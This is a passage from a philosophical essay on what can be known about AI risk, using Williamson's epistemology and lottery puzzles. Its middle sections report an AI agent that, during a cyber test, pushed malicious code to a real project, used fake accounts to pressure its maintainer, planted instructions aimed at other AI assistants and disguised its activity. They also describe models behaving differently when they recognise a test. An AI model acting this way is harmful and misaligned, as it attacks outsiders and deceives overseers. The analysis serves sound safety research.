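In *Knowledge and Its Limits*, Williamson replied that she still knows that there *appears* to be blood on the knife, which makes it probable that there is. But people who trust their eyes may think only about the knife and form no beliefs about how it appears. Since knowledge requires belief, they wouldn't know how it appears. A young child might be able to think that there is blood on a knife without yet being able to think about how things appear.

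Williamson now concedes, at least for the sake of argument, that the woman in the bad case has no evidence for her belief. He instead explains its merit by her *cognitive dispositions*, or habits of forming beliefs, which are the same ones that give people knowledge when they see normally. They fail to give her knowledge only because her circumstances are so unusual. A belief formed on a whim comes from bad dispositions, so we can rate hers more highly without claiming that her evidence supports it.

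Kelly thinks this reply is a step backwards. He compares the demon to a murderer who frames a butler by planting fingerprints and DNA. The murderer relies on people being rational, and those who conclude that the butler did it have strong but misleading evidence. Kelly thinks the demon does the same thing on a larger scale, so its victims should have strong evidence too. He would count experiences as evidence, along with everything we know.

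The comparison isn't decisive, because the people the murderer fools know a good deal, like the police in Williamson's own framing example, so they have plenty of evidence under E=K. The demon's victim may know nothing comparable, and Kelly and Williamson disagree about whether her experience by itself counts as evidence. Still, Kelly has a point against Williamson's reply, since it is odd to say that someone who responds sensibly to everything in front of her has no support for what she believes.

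The problem is less serious when we assess published claims, because someone who believes a false report about an AI system usually still knows that the report made the claim, and that fact can support the false belief.

Dispositions also matter when everything a person believes is true. Williamson describes a member of a hiring committee who carefully reads the applications of candidates of a favoured race and gender and skims the rest. He may then know more good things about one of the favoured candidates than about anyone else. His evidence favours that candidate, and all of it may be knowledge, but he was wrong to gather it so unevenly. A probability can likewise be correct on what someone knows and still be a poor basis for a decision, because the person made little effort to learn anything that might have changed it.

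### Evidence gained by induction

In *Knowledge-First Inferential Evidence*, Williamson answers an argument by Jeffrey Dunn that his view is inconsistent. Suppose someone wakes up, notices that light is coming through the curtains (*E*) and infers that the sun has risen (*A*). Before the person notices the light, the probability of *A* given *E* is 0.9, so conditioning on *E* when they learn it raises the probability of *A* to 0.9. But if the person comes to know *A* by this inference, E=K makes *A* part of their evidence. Its probability must then be 1, which contradicts the 0.9 from conditioning.

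Williamson replies that the two values belong to different times. He uses Dunn's own figures:

| Time | What has happened | *P*(*A* given *E*) | *P*(*A*) | *P*(*E*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *t*₀ | The person has not yet noticed the light | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *t*₁ | The person has learned *E* | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| *t*₂ | The person has inferred *A* and now knows it | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At *t*₁ the probability of *A* rises because the person's evidence now includes *E*. No reasoning is necessary, and the person may not have thought about the sun. The person infers *A* at *t*₂, perhaps a few seconds later, which adds *A* itself to what they know and so to their evidence.

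Dunn had considered a story like this and found the last step mysterious, because nothing new has come in from outside to raise the probability from 0.9 to 1. Williamson answers that new knowledge needn't come from outside. For example, a man sees a woman who looks vaguely familiar, and some minutes after leaving he realises that she was John's sister, so he learns something without seeing anything more.

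Another of his examples is white smoke from the Sistine Chapel, the conventional signal that the cardinals have elected a pope. Someone who sees the smoke can come to know that there is a new pope, even if the smoke had made this slightly less than certain. But they would not have known this if a disaffected Swiss Guard had let off the smoke while he thought the election was still going on, even if there was a new pope.

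The three stages remove the contradiction, but surprisingly, the probability of a false signal drops to 0 once the observer knows the result, though no observation since the first sight of the smoke has excluded it. An observer misled by the guard would have the same experience and be just as confident, but the probability of a new pope on that observer's evidence would stay below 1.

### Evidence for itself and evidence for nothing

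Williamson uses a standard definition, on which a proposition *e* is evidence for *h* if *e* is part of the person's evidence and *P*(*h* given *e*) is greater than *P*(*h*). *P* must be a distribution that doesn't already include *e*. Suppose it gives *e* a probability of 0.3. The probability of *e* given *e* is 1, so *e* is evidence for itself.

Counting a known proposition *e* as evidence for itself sounds circular, and Williamson reports that resistance to this is central to Jessica Brown's criticism of his view in *Fallibilism* (2018). He regards it as a harmless limiting case. In logic, an axiom likewise has a one-line proof that consists of the axiom itself, and people once resisted another limiting case, counting 0 as a number. A person still has to know *e* before *e* can be evidence for anything, and citing *e* again won't help to establish that they know it.

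Necessary truths cause a different difficulty. People know that 2 + 2 = 4, so by E=K it is part of their evidence. But it is true whatever the world is like, so its probability is 1 from the start, and conditioning on it can't raise the probability of anything. By the definition above, then, it isn't evidence for any hypothesis.

Williamson can distinguish the evidence a person *has* from evidence *for* a particular hypothesis, and say that "2 + 2 = 4" is evidence only in the first sense. But this weakens his original argument. Explaining, confirming and ruling out all use evidence for or against particular hypotheses. They may show that such evidence has to be known, without showing that everything a person knows is part of their evidence. The case for E=K then depends more on its simplicity and on how well it fits with probability theory. The figures don't change, since a hypothesis has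 the same probability on *K* whether or not *K* includes simple arithmetic.

### How finely to divide evidence

Probability theory also affects when two sentences count as the same piece of evidence. It treats a proposition as the set of possibilities in which it is true, so two sentences that are true in exactly the same possibilities express the same proposition. Williamson defends this coarse way of dividing evidence in his paper on legal evidence. A drastic consequence is that all necessary truths are the same proposition, so "2 + 2 = 4" has the same content as a theorem that took centuries to prove.

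His reasons are partly practical. Courts have rules about when lawyers may introduce new evidence, which would cause needless trouble if restating an old fact counted as new evidence. People also need to keep evidence over time and pass it on to others. A hostage who thinks "Today I heard raised voices" must think "Yesterday I heard raised voices" to keep the same information the next day, even though the two sentences differ in wording and meaning, because both concern the same day.

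The difficulty is that people may not realise that two sentences express the same proposition. Suppose Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde are real, and Hyde is on trial before a jury that doesn't know they are the same man. On the theory of names that Williamson accepts, "Mr Hyde was present" and "Dr Jekyll was present" express the same proposition. Yet the jurors would treat the first as important evidence and dismiss the second as irrelevant, and would seem quite reasonable to do so.

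Dividing evidence more finely doesn't clearly help. Williamson points out that "furze" and "gorse" are synonyms for the same shrub, but a competent speaker can still be slightly unsure that furze is gorse. To capture that doubt, we would have to treat evidence as different whenever the words differ, and then it would be hard to explain how people who use different words can share evidence. He thinks the Jekyll case misleads us because we judge other people's evidence by imagining ourselves in their position and asking the question in their words. This usually works, but it fails when two names belong to one person.

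For practical purposes, he allows us to model the jury's situation as if the names might refer to different men. That is probably right whenever an identity is in doubt, although the calculation then no longer gives what Williamson would call the real evidential probability. Where there is no such doubt, the coarse view helps prevent counting the same evidence twice. Two articles that describe the same test of an AI model add only one test result to *K*, even if they word it differently.

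### Testing a proposition for *K*

Before putting a proposition into *K*, one can check it against some necessary conditions for knowledge. Failing any of them is enough to keep the proposition out, but meeting them all doesn't prove that someone knows it, since Williamson doesn't define knowledge.

On Williamson's view, a proposition must be true to count as evidence. In one of his examples, a zoo visitor sees a mule cleverly painted to look like a zebra. The visitor believes that it is a zebra and has no reason to doubt it, but that proposition isn't part of the visitor's evidence because it is false. We can apply this test only as well as our own information allows.

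To know something, a person must believe it outright. Someone who only thinks a shop is probably open doesn't know that it is, even if it is open. Their estimate of how likely it is should come out of the calculation, so they can't include "the shop is open" in *K* at the start.

The test is whether the belief could easily have been false. In Hughes's story it could, because almost any other ball from the second bag would have fooled the viewer. The test is harder to apply to beliefs based on statistics.

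Sometimes a person knows only a weaker proposition than the one in question. Suppose someone has taken a drug that gives them a 50% chance of hallucinating, and they see snow falling. It really is snowing, but they aren't in a position to know it. At best they know that it *appears* to be snowing, so that is what should go into *K*. The same applies to a reader who has a claim from a single doubtful source and knows only that the source made it.

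The difference can be large when the hypothesis is improbable. Suppose that, according to a chronicle, a fire destroyed a town's entire archive in 1348, and a historian wonders whether a charter kept there survived. If she knows that the fire destroyed everything, the probability that the charter survived is 0. Suppose instead that she knows only what is in the chronicle, and this makes the fire 90% probable. If the charter had a 50% chance of surviving without the fire, the probability that it survived is 10% × 50%, or 5%, the same as the median probability that AI researchers gave for human extinction or disempowerment.

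## What can be known about current AI systems and trends

Many of the claims people cite for a high or low p(doom) may well be true, but, as with the chronicle's report of the fire, the person citing them often knows only something weaker. To work out what that person knows, one has to look at what the testers or reporters did.

### Test scores

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR is a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. It has put together over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to do it, which it estimates in most cases by paying professionals to do the task. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's probability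 of success from the task's length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the length at which that probability is 50%.

According to METR, an eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human eight hours, not to how long the agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than humans at the tasks they can do. METR also rejects the reading that such an agent can do a day of any professional's work. The tasks are tidier than most jobs because a computer can check the results, and agents do substantially worse when the scoring is holistic instead of automatic. The humans also had as little background for the tasks as a new freelancer would.

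A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning it was estimated to succeed half the time on tasks that take humans that long. Among tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

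As models have improved, they have become harder to measure. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its page that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. When METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks in January, it had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. In June, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on what the model could do. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, and METR could not set the limit. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the problem had grown by November.

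Testers learn more from an agent's success than from its failure. If an agent completes a task and the testers have checked that it didn't cheat, they know it can do the task. If it fails, it might still have succeeded with better tools or more time. But people who argue for a low p(doom) often need a claim about what AI can't do.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real work from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. Readers can know that these models fell short on these tasks, but they can't infer that current AI is unable to do skilled work. Nor can they infer from METR's June evaluation that Mythos 5 could replace a software engineer.

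### The attack on a software project

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that AI agents had attacked real people and organisations during one of its cybersecurity tests. The institute had run the same challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

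The agents were supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was its practice at the time, and that Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs.

In the worst of these, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created several fake accounts to press the maintainer to approve the code. It also planted instructions meant to trick other AI coding assistants. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. The attack failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

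Anyone who has read these accounts can know that Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. The institute and Anthropic both studied the transcripts, and neither had much to gain by inventing a story that embarrassed them both. It is not known that Mythos 5 attacks outsiders whenever it can, and the 34 runs in which it took no such action are evidence against that. The accounts also may not show that this could happen to any customer, because customers normally use models with the safeguards on. How well a rate of 9 in 43 supports a prediction is a separate statistical question.

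### What the model was trying to do

The attack seems most relevant to p(doom) if Mythos 5 was willing to harm real people to achieve its goal. But it called the people it was attacking "personas", so it might have mistaken them for part of the exercise. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted the institute's researchers as unsure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action".

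In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers produced such a summary for the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added to it as many as sixteen pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue, with a simulator responding to its actions so that nobody was at risk. In separate runs, they stopped the model and asked it about the maintainer.

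After about four additions, on average, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed, even with all sixteen additions. When they also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models they tested also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that this would harm real people. That result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

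The replays make an innocent mistake less likely, and so do the reasons Mythos 5 gave for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and the model often inferred from it that the maintainer was an AI agent. But human programmers who use such assistants have these files too. If the file is equally probable whether the maintainer is a human or an AI agent, conditioning on it does not change the relative probability of the two hypotheses.

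Järviniemi and colleagues listed fifteen kinds of clearly invalid justification and found more of them in Mythos 5's answers than in any other model's. Every one they saw favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. If Mythos 5 were just bad at reasoning, one would expect some errors in the other direction and more errors from less capable Anthropic models, but those models made fewer. The researchers suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", probably because its training had favoured completing tasks.

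This explanation fits the results well, but the researchers call it only likely. They had no access to the details of the training, and much of their evidence is what the models wrote in their reasoning or in answer to questions, which is hard to verify. Another problem is that the maintainer in the replays really was simulated, so a model that said so was right, even if its reasons were bad. The researchers don't believe that this affects their main findings about Mythos 5. But because they consider the explanation only likely, it doesn't belong in *K*.

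The most we seem to know about Mythos 5's dispositions is that, in these replays, it kept attacking after receiving ample information that its target was a real outsider. That is disturbing, but it is much weaker than "Mythos 5 wants to hurt people" or "Mythos 5 would seize power if it could". It also counts against the reassuring claim that the model attacked only because nobody had told it the target was real.

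Other incidents support even weaker conclusions. Anthropic describes four cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. An agent's actions on real systems provide much less evidence about its willingness to do harm if it was told the systems were fake.

### When a model can recognise a test

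The replays concern a single incident, so Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise in 60% of its runs. The figure was 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, and zero for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5.

By these numbers, Anthropic appears to have solved the problem after Mythos 5, but the researchers can't say with confidence whether its newer models are better behaved or just better at recognising tests. The newer models were much more likely to suspect that they were in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they would behave as intended, and models that suspect this generally don't attack. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the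 institute and Anthropic disagree about the explanation.

Suppose a model passes a safety test. In the good case, it would behave equally well elsewhere. In the bad case, it behaves well because it recognises the test, and would attack in the same situation in ordinary use. The evaluator could have exactly the same transcript in both cases.

In the bad case the evaluator can't know that the model is safe, because it isn't. It doesn't follow that she can't know it in the good case. A woman who really sees a bloody knife can know that it is there, even though a demon could possibly be deceiving her. But such demons are not a serious possibility, whereas models that recognise tests and behave differently in them already exist. The evaluator is more like a visitor to a zoo where half the animals that look like zebras are painted mules. A visitor who happens to be looking at a real zebra doesn't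 know that it is one. Similarly, the evaluator might be right that the model is safe without knowing it.

She does know that the model didn't attack in these runs. How much this supports the hypothesis that it is safe depends on how often an unsafe model would pass. Suppose the probability that the model is safe was 80% before the test, and that a safe model always passes. If an unsafe model has only a 10% chance of passing, a pass raises the probability to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1), or about 98%. If an unsafe model usually recognises the test and so has a 90% chance of passing, a pass raises it only to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9), or about 82%, and so gives her almost no evidence that the model is safe.

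Searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about tests helps, but it isn't enough. Mythos 5 rarely wrote while working that it might be in an alignment test, but it identified one far more often when asked afterwards what the exercise was for.

A model can also pass for reasons unrelated to good behaviour or to recognising the test. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but when it held back, it mainly gave practical obstacles as the reason. The same was true of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. The newer Anthropic models, by contrast, mainly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. A score of zero may therefore mean different things for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 might well attack if an attack were easier.

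Failed tests are open to a related doubt. GPT-6 Astra usually wrote that its tool results were fabricated. Perhaps it attacked so often because it thought nothing was at stake, and would have been more careful with real people. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such failures as important evidence, partly because some models claim to be in a simulation even when they are dealing with real users. Mythos 5 made this claim to real users in July.

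### Trends

Identifying a trend takes a further step, because one has to compare several measurements and interpret the comparison. In METR's original data, the longest time horizon of any model doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. We plausibly know that AI agents' success on tasks of this kind grew at roughly that rate over that period, although METR notes that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. Judging whether the trend will continue requires extrapolation.

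Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measurement could establish that AI gets twice as capable every seven months, a claim people often derive from this trend. Benchmark points, unlike degrees Celsius, do not always mark equal differences in what they measure, so a small gain in score could be a huge gain in ability, or the reverse. If Lewis is right, test scores can show that one model is better than another, but not that it is twice as good.

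Even a trend measured in good units can mislead about its cause. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was on course to grow 8-fold in 2026 when Todd examined it in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The combined growth rate was bound to rise as Anthropic's share grew, because OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold. Such a rise can look like acceleration even if neither company speeds up. For example, if one company starts out ten times as large as another, and the larger grows 3.5-fold a year and the smaller 10-fold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

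The speed at which AI companies improve their models may be the trend that matters most for p(doom), since AI that helps to build better AI could leave people little time to correct mistakes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside study of this trend. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they wouldn't be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

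Much of the public case for acceleration rests on an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. All of these figures are above 1, so the evidence that *some* acceleration took place is much stronger than the evidence for any particular amount.

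The cause of the acceleration is less certain. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance, but thought other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) reports a clearer causal result from a small experiment. METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the assignment was random, the choice of model is a good explanation of the difference. But this was a pilot with one task, and it compared one AI model with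 another, so it doesn't show that AI makes research as a whole 1.8 times faster.

### What outsiders can learn from redacted evidence

Hardly anyone outside Anthropic can check METR's assessment. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and, in METR's words, "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up its competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say whether they depended on the redacted material.

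Most of what anyone knows comes from other people, so readers can learn something without seeing the evidence for it. If a guard knows that the train leaves at noon and tells a passenger, the passenger can come to know it without seeing a timetable. But the guard can't pass on knowledge that he doesn't have. METR judged it *likely* that the speed of improvement had roughly doubled, with a wide margin on both sides. Since METR doesn't know that the speed has doubled, its readers can't come to know this from the assessment, however much they trust it.

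Readers can know that METR's researchers reached this judgement after seeing the internal data, and that some of the most informative data remains secret. Readers can include these facts in *K*, but the researchers' *K* also contains the data, so the probability of an AI catastrophe may be different for them. Readers can partly make up for this by relying on METR's judgement. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, as METR says, and its researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain how to put it together. Readers can't tell which interpretation they would have favoured.

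Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with the first Mythos model, and had otherwise continued at its old pace. He thinks this argument became untenable once METR included Anthropic's unreleased models.

Company statements need the same care. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In an unpublished version of the report, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that a figure above 2 was plausible. Readers of the public statement would naturally have assumed that Anthropic knew the figure was below 2. Anthropic didn't know this, so its readers didn't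 either, even if it was true.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

An outside assessment may depend heavily on information from the company being assessed. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, its main sources included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, all supplied by Anthropic, along with what METR knew about earlier models. METR also ran a few tests of its own. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. The assessment may still be right, but someone who has read both Anthropic's claims and METR's summary doesn't have two independent sources.

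Further retelling can also change a claim. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) carried an Associated Press story whose summary said that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The summary omitted the words "likely" and "well-specified tasks", and it made the comparison with a single point in time instead of a nineteen-month period.

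Experts' forecasts give outsiders even less knowledge, because nobody yet knows whether they are true. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027, while Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the probability of that at around 6%. Outsiders can still know that well-informed people made these forecasts and disagreed.

### Eight propositions to admit or keep out

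The table gives the status of eight propositions for someone who has read the accounts published up to early December 2026. "Disputed" means informed people can reasonably disagree about whether the evidence amounts to knowledge.

| Proposition | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 attacked a real software project in July 2026 | Known | UK AISI and Anthropic both examined the transcripts and report it |
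| Mythos 5 can do some software tasks that earlier public models failed in METR's tests | Known | METR ran the tasks itself |
| Current AI models can't do a skilled employee's work | Not known | Hong tested six models on one organisation's tasks, and failures don't set a firm upper limit |
| Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards finishing its task | Disputed | The errors all pointed one way, but Järviniemi and colleagues had to rely on the model's own words |
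| Mythos 5 wants to harm people | Not known | A bias towards finishing tasks would explain the attack equally well |
| Opus 5.5 wouldn't attack outsiders in ordinary use | Not known | It never attacked in the simulated scenarios, but it may have recognised the test |
| Anthropic's models have improved faster since October 2025 than before | Disputed | Every estimate is above 1, but the size varies with the method and outsiders can't check the best evidence |
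| AI assistance caused most of that acceleration | Not known | METR itself is substantially uncertain about this |

Two informed people could fill in the third column with the same facts and still disagree about the second without either making a mistake. Suppose that Ruth worked on METR's assessment and Omar has read every public document about it. Ruth has seen results from unreleased models and knows that Anthropic's progress has sped up. Omar thinks it probably has, but he doesn't firmly believe it because he has also read that the estimate can fall to 1.1. Ruth's *K* therefore includes the acceleration, while Omar's includes only METR's report of it.

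They could also differ on an entry even if they have read the same pages. Suppose both study the replays of the July attack. Ruth finds the one-sided errors conclusive and believes outright that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased. Omar thinks a model's written reasoning may be a poor guide to what produced its behaviour, so he suspends judgement. If the bias is real and Ruth's way of judging such cases is reliable, she knows about it and Omar doesn't, because he lacks the belief. If the bias isn't real, she has made a reasonable mistake, and the proposition was never part of her evidence. Omar's caution is reasonable either way, and he can still put into *K* that the errors the researchers found all favoured continuing the attack.

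## Whether statistics about AI systems can yield knowledge of outcomes

Tests of AI systems mostly yield frequencies, such as the 9 runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions, but people who read these figures usually want to know what a system will do next. If a very high success rate could give them that knowledge, "the next use will be safe" would become part of *K*. Otherwise, *K* contains only the success rate, and the next use still has some probability of going wrong. Philosophers have studied this question mainly through lotteries.

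### Lottie's ticket

Williamson describes Lottie, who holds one of 10,000 tickets in a fair lottery with a single winner. She knows that her ticket has a 0.9999 chance of losing and bets accordingly, but she cautiously forms no belief about whether it will lose. The ticket wins. Lottie wasn't mistaken about anything, because her belief about the chance was true and amounted to knowledge. She would have been wrong if she had believed that the ticket would lose.

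"This ticket will lose" is a lottery proposition, one that is very probable on statistical grounds alone. Many philosophers think that nobody can know such a proposition from the odds, even when it is true, and Ebert et al. (2018) count Williamson among them. One reason is that Lottie has the same grounds for thinking that any other ticket will lose. If she could know from the odds that one losing ticket will lose, she could know it of all 9,999. She also knows that one ticket wins, so she could work out the winner before the draw.

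*Lotteries, knowledge, and inconsistent belief* (2020) defends the minority view that someone with a losing ticket can know that it will lose. That view is hard to combine with E=K, because if someone knew of every losing ticket that it would lose, the winning ticket would have a probability of 1 on their evidence before the draw.

Even a chance of 1 does not guarantee knowledge. In Williamson's other example, Indira knows that a fair coin will be tossed infinitely many times. The chance of at least one tails is 1, but it is still possible for every toss to land heads, and in the example every toss does. So Indira does not know that there will be a tails.

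The difference between knowing an outcome and knowing its chance matters when someone has to act. Suppose Lottie's prize is £5,000. If she relies on the premise that her ticket will lose, she should be willing to sell it for a penny, but if she relies on its chance of losing, she should want about 50p. Similarly, a company that treats it as settled that its AI agent won't delete the customer database has no reason to keep a backup in case it does, while a company that knows only that the chance is tiny has a very good reason to keep one.

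### Close possibilities

Williamson appeals to safety, the condition that a belief could not easily have been false, to explain why Lottie can't know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* gives one of his formulations: "If one knows, one could not easily have been wrong in a similar case". Philosophers usually explain this using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have gone, some closer to the actual world than others. For Williamson, a person doesn't know something if they believe it falsely in even one close world. Duncan Pritchard, another defender of safety, allows knowledge despite a few errors in worlds that are near but not very near.

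How close a possibility is doesn't depend on how probable it is. Lottie's ticket could have won if the balls had tumbled slightly differently, and so could every other ticket. *Three conceptions of risk* points out that this holds however many tickets there are, so adding tickets makes a win less probable but no more remote. By contrast, someone who reads in a careful newspaper that her ticket lost seems to know it, even if misprints are more common than lottery wins. If the newspaper checks its results thoroughly, a misprint could not easily have happened.

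Williamson wants safety to explain how people extend their knowledge by deduction. Suppose each of a thousand pumps has an independent 99.9% chance of starting tomorrow, and a technician knows of each one that it will start. The chance that they all start is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If knowledge required only truth and a high chance, she could know each of these facts but not that all the pumps will start, which follows trivially from them. On the safety account, if no pump fails in any close world, then "they all start" is true in every close world, so she can know that too. In *Probability and Danger* (2009), Williamson accepts that people can, in extreme cases, know truths that are objectively improbable.

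The belief must actually be based on the deduction. In *Modal Epistemology and the Logic of Counterfactuals*, Williamson imagines someone who recognises poodles reliably but mistakes wolves for dogs. When she sees a poodle, her belief that it is a poodle may be safe while her belief that it is a dog is not, because she could easily have taken a wolf for a dog. He suggests that the problem disappears if we consider only cases in which she infers that the animal is a dog from its being a poodle.

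### Five million marbles

In *Knowledge and Objective Chance*, Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio use falling marbles to illustrate a difficulty that safety faces with knowledge of the future. According to quantum mechanics, a dropped marble has a minute chance of tunnelling through the floor. If every event with any chance of happening counted as a close possibility, nobody could know that a marble will land on the floor. A defender of safety therefore has to say that some events with a small chance are not close possibilities.

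It is much harder to deny that events with a *high* chance are close. If a washing machine has a high chance of breaking down, surely it could easily break down. But this is enough to threaten ordinary knowledge of the future. With an invented tunnelling chance of one in a million, far higher than the real one, the argument goes like this:

1. Five million people drop a marble at the same moment, and each believes that their own marble will land on the floor.
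2. If any of them knows this, they all do (provided no marble actually tunnels). They have the same kind of evidence, and what strangers are dropping elsewhere should make no difference.
3. If they all know it, then by safety there is no close possibility in which any of the marbles tunnels.
4. But the chance that at least one of five million marbles tunnels is more than 99%.
5. Events with a high chance happen in some close possibility, so there is a close possibility in which a marble tunnels.
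6. This contradicts step 3, so they don't all know. By step 2, none of them does.

AI products create the same structure as this outlandish example. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a rare failure can depend on something very like a lottery draw. Suppose an AI agent leaks its user's data once in a million uses, and five million people use it today. Each may believe, on the same grounds, that it won't leak their data, but at least one of them is almost certainly wrong.

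One way out is to require only that the belief be true in *most* close possibilities. The people with marbles can then know where their marbles will land, but Lottie can also know that her ticket will lose, if it does. Deduction also becomes unreliable, because two premises can each be true in most close possibilities when their conjunction isn't. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio add that this weaker condition counts some beliefs that are true by luck as knowledge. A pyromaniac expects a dry match to light because matches of that brand always have. This one wouldn't have lit by friction, but a freak burst of radiation lights it. Her belief is true, and true in most close possibilities, yet she doesn't seem to have known the match would light.

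Another option is to judge closeness separately for each belief, so that only what could easily have happened to *this* marble matters. Each person can then know about their own marble without anyone knowing that all five million will land. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio consider this a serious option, although it probably means giving up deduction from many premises. They are less impressed by judging closeness separately for each person. This still limits how much one person can know about the future, and the results are absurd if beliefs about what matters most to that person get priority. Someone might know that a friend will live through the night, but not know this of a stranger with equally good prospects, just because they care less about the stranger.

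The remaining option is to deny that events with a high chance must be close. Williamson in effect does this when he allows knowledge of improbable truths. Everyone can then know that their marble will land, and anyone who learns this from all of them can deduce that no marble will tunnel, even though the chance that none will is under 1%. But knowledge then no longer has much to do with danger in the ordinary sense, and that connection was a large part of safety's appeal.

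Suppose that today, by good luck, the leaking agent leaks nobody's data. If all five million users knew in advance that it wouldn't leak theirs, the probability of a leak on their combined knowledge would be 0, though the chance of a leak was over 99%. Williamson can avoid this by treating a leak of any one user's data as a close possibility, like a lottery win. But then he has to explain why such a leak is close and a tunnelling marble isn't, and he can't cite their chances, which are the same in these examples.

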